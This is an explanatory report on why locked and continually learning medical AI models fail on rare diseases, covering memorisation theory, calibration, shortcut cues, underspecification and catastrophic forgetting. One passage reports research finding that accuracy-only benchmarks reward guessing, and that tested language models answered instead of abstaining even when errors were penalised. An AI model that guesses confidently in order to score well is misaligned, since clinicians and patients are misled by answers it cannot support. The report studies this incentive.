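# Locked and Continually Learning Medical AI: Failures on Rare Cases Outside the Training Data

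## What locked and continually learning medical AI are, and what counts as a rare case

Medical AI is software that uses patterns in past patients' data to detect a disease, predict its course or suggest what to do about it. Most of it is locked, meaning that a company trains a model on a fixed collection of records or images, tests it, and stops it from learning further before any hospital uses it. Researchers have also built continually learning models, which keep learning from new patients while in use. Locked models have trouble with uncommon patients, and the hope is that continually learning models will have less.

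Suppose a hospital uses a model that looks for disease on chest X-rays. It was trained on several hundred thousand films, tens of thousands of which showed pneumonia, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and it detects these findings about as well as a radiologist. The hospital then runs it on a film from a patient with pulmonary alveolar proteinosis, a rare disease in which protein-rich material slowly fills the air sacs. Perhaps four of the training films showed this disease. The patient's film has hazy white patches on both sides, which look much like fluid from a failing heart, and the model gives a high score for heart failure. The patient may now get the wrong treatment, even though the software has not malfunctioned.

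The *training set* is the set of examples the company uses to fit the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an image into an answer. The *training distribution* is the wider mix of patients, diseases, equipment and practices from which those examples came. The *test set* is a separate set of examples used to measure performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, says in its AI glossary that test data should be independent of the training data.

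*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and it depends on the score threshold for flagging. *AUC*, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both are averages, so a handful of patients barely changes them. Suppose a test set has 1,000 abnormal films, five of which show alveolar proteinosis. If the model flags 900 of the other 995 but none of the five, its sensitivity is 90.0%; if it had also flagged all five, its sensitivity would be 90.5%. If its AUC is 0.95 for the other abnormal films and 0.5 for the five, the overall AUC is 0.948.

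### Locked, versioned and continually learning models

The usual definition of a locked model comes from FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. By that definition, a locked algorithm always returns an identical output for an identical input, and using it does not alter it. The chest X-ray model fits this definition because it will give the same film the same score in March and in November. The company's measurements from before the sale therefore still describe the software on the ward. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), FDA researchers Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues describe locking as a guard against behaviour that nobody has evaluated, but add that it does not guarantee steady performance, because the setting around the model keeps changing.

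A *continually learning* model updates its parameters from a stream of new cases while in use. For example, when a radiologist corrects its reading of a film, the corrected film becomes a training example and the parameters change slightly. The same film may then get a different score in November from the one it got in March, which is the intended result if the March score was wrong. But someone has to supply the right answer, and in medicine it often comes late. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, call this "ground truth lag" and give it as a reason for reassessing models in stages.

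A continually learning model may also become several different models. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that copies at different hospitals will diverge if each learns from its own patients, until the same film gets different answers at different hospitals. The differences could be large for rare diseases, because a copy in a referral centre for lung disease might receive a dozen cases of alveolar proteinosis while a copy in a small general hospital receives none.

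A *versioned* model falls between locked and continually learning models. Its maker retrains it in separate steps after release, and each step produces a fixed version that people can test before using it. According to Burgon and colleagues, the usual triggers for retraining are a known change in the input, a drop in performance, a large new batch of data, or better technology. Testers can check the new version on fresh data and on the test data from earlier versions. Its performance on the older data is called *retention*.

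Sources use "adaptive" and "learning" inconsistently. Burgon and colleagues call versioned models "adaptive AI", while the FDA's glossary treats "adaptive model" as a synonym for a model that learns continually, and Hatherley and Sparrow use "adaptive" the same way. Lee and colleagues use "learning medical AI" to cover planned updates, recalibration and even behaviour that drifts with context, so the term does not imply real-time learning at the bedside. A claim that "adaptive" or "learning" systems do better on some group of patients means little unless the reader knows whether and when the parameters changed.

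Most AI devices that FDA has authorised are locked. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, described AI devices on the market that way at the end of 2024, and Burgon and colleagues still call locked models the traditional choice in 2026. The devices that do change are mostly updated in planned versions. A maker can get permission for these in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which FDA covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

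### Where the definition of "locked" strains

FDA's wording combines two properties, giving the same answer every time and not changing with use. An ordinary image classifier that doesn't change with use also gives the same answer every time, but a language model may not. It writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. As Shyr, Ren and colleagues explain in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (2025), the draws can differ between runs even when the prompt and every parameter are the same. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) treats older, non-generative models as generally reproducible and notes that makers may intend generative ones to give variable outputs for the same input.

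A model's answers can vary widely between runs on the kind of film in the opening example. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* had general-purpose models analyse the same chest X-rays three times. For breathing tubes, agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

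In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how such variation can affect patients. They gave six models 54 difficult emergency cases, three times each, and two emergency physicians scored the answers. For 34 combinations of case and model, at least one of the three answers was dangerous, but all three were dangerous for only three of those combinations. Testing each case once per model would, on average, have caught fewer than half of the 34. The two physicians agreed only moderately, so some of the variation may come from the scoring. The models date from late 2025.

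Much of the variation in a model's answers is harmless. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that small open models seldom repeated their wording, but the meaning of their answers stayed close, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.97 between runs. Variation is also not a sign that a case is rare. Shyr and colleagues ran three older models 100 times per prompt on 518 questions from the US medical licensing examination and on 90 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a programme for people whose illness remained unexplained after earlier investigation. The answers varied less for the patients than for the exam questions. Consistency did not track accuracy either, so a model can be consistently wrong about a rare disease.

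Language models can give different answers to identical requests even at the most deterministic settings available. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested this on fourteen commercial deployments (seven models, each through two routes). The task was to check device documents against requirements, which is quite different from diagnosis. Over two days, twelve of the fourteen changed at least one verdict. Many of them did not allow sampling to be turned off, so this part of the study cannot isolate the cause.

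Suzuki's other experiment comes closer. It ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a dedicated server with eight senders at once. With a mode that makes each calculation independent of other requests sharing the processor, all 350 outputs matched the reference byte for byte. With that mode off, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict on five. The weights (parameters) were the same throughout, so whether this model meets the first half of FDA's definition depends on the server's settings.

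Retrieval also makes the definition hard to apply, because a system's answers can change while its model's weights stay fixed. Some systems search a collection of documents, such as current medical journals, and add what they find to the model's prompt. A doctor who asks such a system about a disease first described last month may get a good answer, although the model was never trained on it. Suzuki's pipeline does this with device documents. When Suzuki added a document, had the system assess it and then deleted it, the database returned to its earlier state byte for byte. Training cannot be undone as cleanly unless someone has kept the old weights. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) describes image models that also adjust to a task without updating their weights, using a few worked examples supplied with a new scan.

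Hatherley and Sparrow's definition is more useful. They call a model locked if its parameters are fixed before clinical use and do not change with use. By this definition, a language model with fixed parameters is locked even if its answers vary or it has a search engine attached. A model with a search engine may answer differently as its library grows, so anyone testing it needs to record which library it had. FDA has yet to decide how to test such devices. It invited comments until October 2026 on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency accepts in the paper that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices.

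### Three situations behind one phrase

When a model fails on an unusual case, engineers often say the case was "outside the training distribution". The phrase covers at least three situations and, strictly speaking, is wrong for the patient with alveolar proteinosis.

That patient is a *rare case*, meaning a kind of case that belongs to the training distribution but has few or no examples in the training set. The hospitals that supplied the films occasionally treat such people. Liu and colleagues count a disease as rare when it affects fewer than one person in 10,000. If one film in 10,000 shows a given disease, a random training set of 10,000 films will contain no example of it about 37% of the time. A rare case can also involve a common disease, such as pneumonia in someone whose heart lies on the right side of the chest.

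COVID-19 in early 2020 was an *unseen condition*, a disease with no training examples at all, for any model whose films dated from 2019 or before. More data from those years would not have helped. A classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses could not return the right one because the list did not contain it. The best available result was a high score for some general abnormality, or *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer and passes the case to a clinician. (A rare disease that bad luck has kept out of the training set puts the model in the same position.)

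It is hard to establish that anything is absent from a large generative model's training data. FDA observes that these datasets are often so big that developers cannot know everything in them. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose uncirculated cases, and 53 of their 54 had never appeared online. Those patients were new to the models, but the training data probably included their diseases.

*Distribution shift* is a change in the mix of cases, equipment or practice between training and use. For example, a hospital might replace its X-ray machines with another manufacturer's. The patients and their pneumonia are the same, but the images differ in contrast and noise, so the model may make errors even on its most common finding. In 2019, FDA listed support for CT scanners from additional manufacturers as a type of modification. Burgon and colleagues simulated such a shift, using populations defined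 by the source of the X-rays and how they were acquired. When they moved gradually from one population to another, the existing model performed worst on the new test data at the step where the second population first appeared.

Zhu, writing about models that outline organs and lesions, draws a similar distinction and warns against grouping such difficulties under a single out-of-distribution label. They can occur together, as when a rare disease turns up on a new scanner. Zhu also warns that a measure of how atypical a case looks does not show how likely the model is to fail on it. The chest with its heart on the right looks very strange but may be easy to read, while the film of alveolar proteinosis is dangerous because it looks like an everyday case of heart failure.

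### Diseases that become common and diseases that stay rare

A new disease and a permanently rare one can pose the same problem for a model at first, because it has few or no examples of either. In January 2020, the chest X-ray model in the example had no X-rays of COVID-19 and four of alveolar proteinosis, and it would have done badly on both. By that summer, a busy hospital could have had hundreds of COVID-19 X-rays, each confirmed by a laboratory test. A model that learned from them, continuously or in a new version, had enough examples for COVID-19 to become an ordinary condition within months.

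There is no such supply of alveolar proteinosis cases. If a disease shows on one chest film in 10,000, a hospital that takes 50,000 films a year can expect five examples a year, and none in about two months out of three. A continually learning model there would also train on some 49,995 other films, and training on new data can weaken what a model learned from earlier examples, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Twenty such hospitals could pool a hundred examples a year through federated learning, discussed by Hatherley and Sparrow, in which hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own data. But a company could use the same hundred examples to train the next locked version, so the gain comes mostly from pooling rather than from continual learning.

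Success with COVID-19 is therefore weak evidence of success with diseases that stay rare. A locked model's errors on rare diseases may also be harder to detect. If it misreads a spreading disease, it does so every day and someone is likely to notice, but it may misread alveolar proteinosis only five times a year, with a different doctor seeing each error.

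## Theory: why a fixed training set leaves rare cases poorly learned

Suppose a lung condition shows on one chest X-ray in 20,000, and a company trains a model on 200,000 X-rays from ordinary practice. The training set will contain about 10 cases, although by chance it could contain four or 17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its average error over all 200,000 X-rays, and the 10 cases carry 0.005% of the weight in that average. If training uses batches of 100 X-rays, about one batch in 200 contains a case.

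The condition also barely affects test scores, which are averages. If 5% of X-rays show some disease, the condition accounts for one abnormal film in 1,000, and missing every case lowers overall sensitivity by 0.1 percentage points. On a test set of 20,000 films, a sensitivity near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the drop would go unnoticed.

The model may still learn something from the ten cases. Modern neural networks have far more parameters than training examples and usually fit almost everything in the training set, including oddities and mislabelled films. Fitting ten films, or one, is useful only if it helps the model with the next patient.

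### What a single example is worth

An influential model in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class of images as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pneumonia, for instance, might include cases in small children, cases hidden behind the heart, and cases on blurred films taken at the bedside. The subpopulations need not match any category a doctor would use, because they depend on how the algorithm represents images. A few are common and many are rare, but together the rare ones make up a sizeable share of all cases (a "long tail"). The learning algorithm is not told beforehand which subpopulations are common, and it may be unable to classify a subpopulation accurately until it has had at least one example from it.

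Some subpopulations will have exactly one example in the training set, known as a *singleton*. If nothing else in the training set helps the model predict a singleton's label, the model can fit it only by memorising that label. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that the trained model labels an example correctly when the example was in the training set, minus the probability that it does so when the example was left out.

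Memorising a singleton helps if its subpopulation is frequent enough to turn up again, with a frequency of around 1/*n* for a training set of *n* examples. It is pointless if the film was a one-off. A single example does not show which of these is true, so the best policy is to memorise them all. Feldman's theorem gives the price of not doing so:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

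τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is an average over the frequencies it might have. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among *n* examples with probability *n*α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighting each possible frequency by that probability gives τ₁, the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. A model that gets that single example wrong will tend to get the rest of the subpopulation wrong too, which adds τ₁ to its error.

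Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common). About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, so getting every singleton wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points of error. A learner that guesses among ten equally common classes gets a tenth of the singletons right, so its excess error is about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable 15%. With two classes, the excess is 4 points, on top of an unavoidable 8.5%.

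These figures depend on the shape of the tail. Feldman proves that ignoring singletons adds almost no error if every subpopulation is either common or vanishingly rare, with no frequencies near 1/*n*. The theorem also concerns total error, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular disease. A model that fits everything except the 10 cases of the lung condition has an excess error of about one in 20,000, which is nearly optimal by this measure even though the model is no use to those patients.

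Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on collections of everyday photographs. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training images, and compared networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. This let them find cases where memorising one training image made a large difference to accuracy on a particular test image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set) depended on memorised images in this way, 1,298 of them on just one memorised image.

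Feldman and Zhang then removed the influential images from the training set of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. These made up at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training images. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that drop came from the 888 test images that depended on the removed ones, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Some of the pairs of training and test images are artefacts, since the strongest influences nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs were images that only looked similar. Medical collections may have the same artefact if films of one patient appear in both the training and test sets.

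Anything that limits memorisation should therefore hurt unusual patients most. Developers limit it when they compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, or when they use differential privacy, a training method that restricts how much any one patient's record can affect the model. Feldman calculates the effect for 5,000 subpopulations and ten classes, with memorisation limited to half its full strength. With 50,000 examples, the limit adds 1.5 percentage points to a lowest possible error of 1.8%. With 10,000 examples, it adds 3.5 points to a lowest possible error of 11.3%. If 50,000 films from adults and 10,000 from children fitted these assumptions, the same compression would add more than twice as much error for the children.

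A network that memorises unusual films will also memorise wrong labels. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, argue that researchers often fail to separate rare classes, unusual examples of common classes, and noise. In a hospital, the rare class might be alveolar proteinosis, the unusual example might be pneumonia in a patient whose heart lies on the right, and the noise might be a normal film mislabelled as pneumonia. A developer who filters out "hard" examples to remove the mislabelled film may also remove the film of the patient whose heart lies on the right.

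### Estimating what the training set lacks

Some kinds of case will have no training examples. Their combined share of future cases is the *missing mass*. I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The missing mass is roughly the share of training examples that are singletons, meaning the only example of their kind.

If one film is removed at random from the training set, the remaining films will include no other of its kind exactly when it was a singleton, so the chance of finding no match is the singleton share. The next patient's film is in much the same position as the removed film, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about equal to the singleton share.

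For example, suppose there are 1,000 diseases that each appear on one film in 200,000. A training set of 200,000 films will have exactly one example of about 368 of them and no examples of about 368 others. The single examples make up 0.18% of the training set, and the absent diseases will make up the same share of future films. In Feldman's Zipf example, the estimate implies that about 17% of future cases come from subpopulations with no training example. Guessing among ten classes gets nine-tenths of those cases wrong, which accounts for the unavoidable error of 15%.

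Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that the gap between the estimated and true missing mass shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* for any distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error at about 0.61/*n*. For 200,000 films, that means a typical error of at most 0.17 percentage points, which is small for most values of the missing mass but nearly as large as a missing mass of 0.18%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can keep the error small relative to the missing mass for every distribution.

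In medicine, the estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If a company sorts its films under 14 broad findings, it will have no singletons and the estimate will be zero, but if it counts every combination of disease, age, posture and scanner, most films could be singletons. The estimate is useful for a fixed list of diagnoses, but not for the subpopulations that matter for a network's performance, because nobody has labelled them.

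### When a low probability is the right answer

A model can also miss the lung condition after learning it well. Before anyone looks at the film, the odds of the condition are 1 to 19,999. Suppose the film has findings that are 500 times as likely in patients with the condition as in those without it. Multiplying the odds by 500 gives about 1 to 40, or a probability of 2.4%. A model that flags films only when the probability reaches 50%, or even 10%, will not flag this one.

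The 2.4% is correct, because about 40 of every 41 patients with films like this one do not have the condition. A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match what happens. Kalai and Vempala use the traditional example of a weather forecaster. It rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

Whether the model should flag all 41 depends on how much worse it is to miss the condition than to order an unnecessary scan. If it is 100 times as bad, the best threshold is about 1%, so the model's 2.4% estimate justifies a scan and it should flag them all. If the scan then shows independent findings that are also 500 times as likely with the condition as without it, the probability rises to about 93%. A threshold chosen for common diseases would have hidden the original 2.4% estimate.

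Sensitivity at an ordinary threshold cannot distinguish this model from one that gives every film a probability of one in 20,000. That model is also calibrated, but it has learned nothing about which patients have the condition. Both models would have a sensitivity of zero for the condition. The uninformed model would have an AUC of 0.5, while the informed one would have a higher AUC because it ranks patients with the condition above most others. Lowering the threshold would therefore help only the informed model.

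With only 10 training cases, the factor of 500 is uncertain. Suppose the findings appear in five of the 10 cases and in 0.1% of other films. The true share among patients with the condition could plausibly be between 19% and 81%, so the probability that the new patient has the condition would be between 0.9% and 3.9%. More cases would narrow that range, but even its upper end is below a 10% threshold.

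### Cues that fail on unusual patients

Models can also learn a *shortcut feature*, something that accompanies a disease in the training data without being part of it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous. A chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung, can be a similar cue on X-rays. These cues work for most patients in the training data but fail for patients whom no doctor has yet marked or treated, who most need a diagnosis.

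Language models often rely on keywords and familiar phrasing instead of reasoning about the subject, according to *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*. Such a model may do well on a textbook description of a rare disease but badly when a patient describes the same disease in their own words.

A model is especially likely to learn accidental cues for rare diseases. If 10,000 irrelevant features, such as a slight tilt or a bright corner, are each independently present on half of all films, about ten of them will appear by chance on all 10 films of the lung condition. Only one in 1,024 other films will have all ten features, so in the training data the combination is about 1,000 times as common with the condition as without it. The combination therefore appears twice as informative as the real findings, although it is useless for diagnosing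 the next patient. With 1,000 cases of the condition, such a coincidence would practically never happen.

Shortcuts do not fully explain these failures. If the training data simply rewarded the wrong cue, D'Amour and colleagues argue, identically trained models should have the same defects, but in their experiments the models often did not. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere, much as a system with more unknowns than equations has many solutions. In one experiment, models for reading retinal photographs differed only in the random seed (the number that sets the starting parameters and other arbitrary choices). They performed alike on familiar types of camera but diverged in both AUC and calibration on a type absent from training.

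Even without a distribution shift such as a new camera, test results may not determine how a model handles rare cases. Two models might agree on everything except the lung condition, which one always detects and the other always misses. They would differ on only one of the 20,000 films in the test set, so the company would have almost no basis for choosing between them, and which one reaches patients may depend on the random seed.

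Choosing the model with the best validation score does not solve this. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained sets of models that scored similarly on familiar data but behaved differently on unfamiliar data. It concluded that performance on familiar data does not reliably predict which model will do better elsewhere, and that a good result on unfamiliar data can also be an accident. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the point to medical imaging. Because results vary between seeds of the same model, researchers need stronger evidence than usual to claim that one model beats another.

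### High confidence on unfamiliar films

A wrong diagnosis of a rare case would do less harm if the model gave it a low probability, but often it does not. A classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses usually converts its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the list contains heart failure, pneumonia and "normal", and an X-ray showing a disease not on the list gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The standard conversion raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives heart failure a probability of 94%. That probability is based only on how heart failure scored against the other two entries.

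The model's probability can even rise when a film is unlike those in the training set. In many networks, a raw score keeps growing as the feature behind it gets stronger. If the patches on another film were denser than any in the training set and doubled the scores to 8, 2 and 0, the probability of heart failure would rise to 99.7%. Good calibration on the test set does not rule this out, because so few test films have such dense patches.

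Language models can decline to answer, but the usual way of scoring them discourages it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most of the popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They gave four leading models from late 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions and stated how errors and abstentions would count. When the penalty for an error was equivalent to three or nine points, all four models ended up with negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalties was not enough to make these models suitably cautious, although the questions were general knowledge and the result does not measure overconfidence about patients.

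### How far pretraining weakens the argument

Feldman's figures depend mainly on the assumption that a model cannot work out the label of an unseen subpopulation from the others. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) extend the theory using independent subpopulations in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They concede that independence is "a significant simplification" for images and language, but expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it.

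Developers *pretrain* many current models on a very large and varied collection of images or text before adapting them to a task. What a model learns in pretraining can transfer to cases missing from the hospital's data. For example, a model that has learned about pneumonia and about mirror images may be able to recognize pneumonia in a mirrored chest even if it was never trained on an example.

Feldman's theorem still holds with transfer, because it counts only the singletons that the model gets wrong, but the errors it predicts are smaller. Suppose transfer lets a model correctly label 80% of subpopulations it has never seen. In the Zipf example with ten classes, the unavoidable error falls from 15% to 3.4%, and the extra error from not memorising singletons falls from 7 percentage points to 1.6. The 80% is a made-up figure, and benchmarks are needed to measure how well real models do on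 unseen conditions.

Kalai and colleagues distinguish patterns that a model can learn, such as grammar, from arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. This distinction suggests which cases should benefit from transfer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, their theorem implies that a language model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training can reduce such errors, for instance by teaching the model to abstain. Recognizing a rare disease involves both patterns and arbitrary facts. The disease's appearance on an X-ray follows partly from anatomy, which a model can learn from other diseases. But that a particular combination of haziness and mild symptoms suggests alveolar proteinosis is more like an arbitrary fact, so the training data has to include it.

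A model can also learn about a rare disease from text. A disease that shows on one X-ray in 20,000 may feature in thousands of journal articles, so it is not a singleton for a model trained on those articles. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why pretraining should lead a model to invent facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. The risk for a language model therefore depends on how rarely people write about a disease, and is much greater for a recently described syndrome with two published cases than for the lung condition. Collecting more data does not necessarily remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many long-tailed distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows.

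An experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests that networks learn unusual examples mainly while forming their internal representation of the data. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its representation fixed, and retrained just the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images showed substantial memorisation, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Their explanation is that the representation already encoded the unusual images. If this holds for medical models and a company adds a new last layer to a pretrained network, the model's performance on a rare disease will depend heavily on whether the pretraining data included that disease or something like it.

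Pretraining does little to overcome a low base rate. If the film can raise the odds of the lung condition over heart failure by no more than the factor of 500, a model trained on every published case report should still assign the lung condition a probability of 2.4%.

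## Theory: what learning after deployment can and cannot add for rare cases

The model in the last section had 10 training cases of a lung condition that shows on one film in 20,000. A hospital that takes 50,000 films a year would add an average of 2.5 cases a year, so it would need about four years to collect another 10. If the model updates every quarter, the average update contains 0.625 cases, and about 54% of updates contain none. Updating more often would not add cases, and about 81% of monthly updates and more than 99% of daily ones would contain none.

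Twenty such hospitals together can expect 50 cases a year, or 10 in about ten weeks. After a year, a new locked model trained on the pooled films would have learned from about 60 cases, as many as a model that had learned continuously from all 20 hospitals.

Continuous learning would make those cases available sooner. With yearly retraining, the model lacks an average of 25 of the cases collected so far when it assesses a patient with the condition. This gap is large in the first year but small after five years, when the training set contains about 260 cases. Quarterly retraining reduces the average gap to about six. If each hospital's copy learns only from its own patients, as in the diverging copies that Hatherley and Sparrow describe, it gains 2.5 cases a year, a twentieth of what the pooled locked model gains.

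More cases also make the model's estimates more precise. With 60 cases, half of them showing the relevant findings, the plausible range around the 2.4% estimate narrows from 0.9–3.9% to 1.8–3.1%.

Even a few extra cases can remove accidental cues. In the earlier example, about ten irrelevant features happened to appear on all 10 films of the condition. Each additional case roughly halves that number, so three more would leave about one. This works only if the model trains on the old and new cases together. If an update contains only one new case and no older ones, about 5,000 of the 10,000 irrelevant features will appear on that film.

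### How an update erases a rare disease

An update changes the model's parameters to reduce its error on the films in that update. If none of the quarter's 12,500 films shows the condition, the error doesn't measure whether the model can still recognise it. Catastrophic forgetting happens because the parameters that encode the condition also help the model read other films. They change as the model adapts to the new films, and nothing in the update corrects any resulting loss in its ability to recognise the condition.

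Some of the new films also directly lower the model's score for the condition. About 0.1% of films without the condition show the same findings, which makes 12 or 13 of these lookalikes a quarter. The model gives each a 2.4% probability of having the condition, but their label is zero. Under the standard training loss, each film's pull on the model's raw score equals the gap between probability and label, so together the lookalikes pull it down by about 12.5 × 0.024, or 0.3. One true case with the findings pulls it up by 0.976. These pulls balance over many quarters because there is one such case for every 40 lookalikes, but in a quarter without a case, the lookalikes pull the score down with nothing to offset them.

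The damage depends on how much each update changes the model. If updates are small, the model's estimated probability of a rare case will drift down in most quarters, jump in a few, and stay near the correct value on average. A model that trains repeatedly on one quarter's films will fit that quarter closely, and if the quarter had no rare cases, the best-fitting probability is zero.

In Feldman's theory, models handle unusual examples partly by memorising them. Memorised details can fade, and Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* using privacy attacks, which try to extract or identify a model's training data. They found that standard image, speech and language models became less vulnerable to attacks on examples they had not seen recently, though they also showed that a model can in theory retain an example forever.

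*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on part of a dataset and then continued training it on the rest. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly, atypical ones slowly and typical ones never. The second part was a random share of the same data, so it probably included similar atypical examples, which may have slowed the forgetting. A model updated on a quarter's data with no cases of the lung condition might forget the condition faster.

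Accuracy also fell more steeply for rare classes in an experiment by Liu, Liu and Cui (*Prior-free Balanced Replay*, 2024). They trained a network on ten classes of everyday photographs in five stages, from the most common classes to the rarest, with no protection against forgetting. Because the rare classes came last, the experiment does not fully separate the effect of rarity from that of order.

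### Protecting what the model has learned

The most direct protection is *replay*, which mixes stored old films into each update. The model then minimises

error on new films + λ × error on stored films

where λ sets how much the old films count. *LibContinual* (2025), which describes a software library for continual learning, notes that the results depend on the size and quality of the store. A random store of 1,000 films would contain 0.05 cases of the lung condition on average, so there is a 95% chance that it contains none. To have a 95% chance of at least one case, the store would need about 60,000 films.

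*Balanced* replay reserves space for each disease. All 10 cases would take up only 1% of a store of 1,000. But this distorts the base rate. If half the films in each training batch come from the store, the condition makes up about 0.5% of what the model sees, 100 times its real share, and the model assigns a probability of about 70% to a film that should get 2.4%. The developer can correct this by dividing the model's predicted odds by 100.

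Missing labels are harder to correct for, because balancing requires someone to know which films show which disease. Balancing also cannot reserve space for subpopulations that nobody has named, such as pneumonia hidden behind the heart. Liu, Liu and Cui do not need to know how common each class is, because they favor examples the model is uncertain about, and rare classes tend to produce more uncertainty. Their method could keep a film the model is unsure of, but it would pass over a case of alveolar proteinosis that the model confidently classifies as heart failure.

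Replay can also run short of cases. *Bi-CRCL* (2026) tested a continual learning method on medical images. It stored up to 2,000 images for replay on most datasets but only 400 on two, because some classes in those two had too few examples. Replay did not consistently help, and it slightly lowered final accuracy on most datasets. The method already had other protection against forgetting, so this result does not show that a model without such protection can do without replay.

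A second remedy stores no patient data. *Elastic weight consolidation*, which *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes, penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks:

error on new films + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ\* is the old value of a parameter, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates its importance, averaged over the old films. A parameter that matters only for the rare lung condition affects 10 films in 200,000, so its importance score is roughly 20,000 times lower than that of a parameter that matters equally for every film. The penalty therefore strongly limits changes to the parameters used to detect pneumonia, but lets those used only for the rare condition change almost freely.

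*Distillation* uses the old model as a teacher and penalises the new model when its probabilities differ from the old one's. It can protect a rare disease even when an update contains no cases of it. The old model gave the disease a probability of 2.4% on each of the dozen lookalike films, and the penalty pulls the new model towards 2.4% instead of zero. But only a dozen of the 12,500 films are lookalikes, and Sakai and Hotta (2026), in *Dynamic Distillation and Gradient Consistency for Robust Long-Tailed Incremental Learning*, argue that when classes are very unequal in size, distillation mostly preserves the common ones. Distillation also preserves mistakes. If the old model gave heart failure a probability of 94% on a film showing alveolar proteinosis, the penalty pulls the new model towards the same wrong answer.

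The simplest safeguard is to keep every film and retrain on all of them, as the maker of a versioned model can do. The 10 cases then always contribute to the training error. Sakai and Hotta point out that privacy rules or laws may stop health systems from keeping raw data indefinitely. Keeping only the rare cases takes much less space, but a patient with a one-in-20,000 disease is easier to identify than one with pneumonia.

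### Late and missing labels

All of this assumes that the hospital eventually learns what each patient had. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) list delayed outcomes and missing ground truth among the main obstacles to monitoring medical AI. These problems are especially likely with rare diseases, since doctors often diagnose them only after ruling out common ones.

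If a biopsy confirms the lung condition six months after the film, a model that updates every quarter has already trained on that film with whatever label the record held at the time, perhaps heart failure. The developer can make the model wait six months before using any film, but then it learns only from patients seen at least six months ago and loses much of its advantage over a versioned model.

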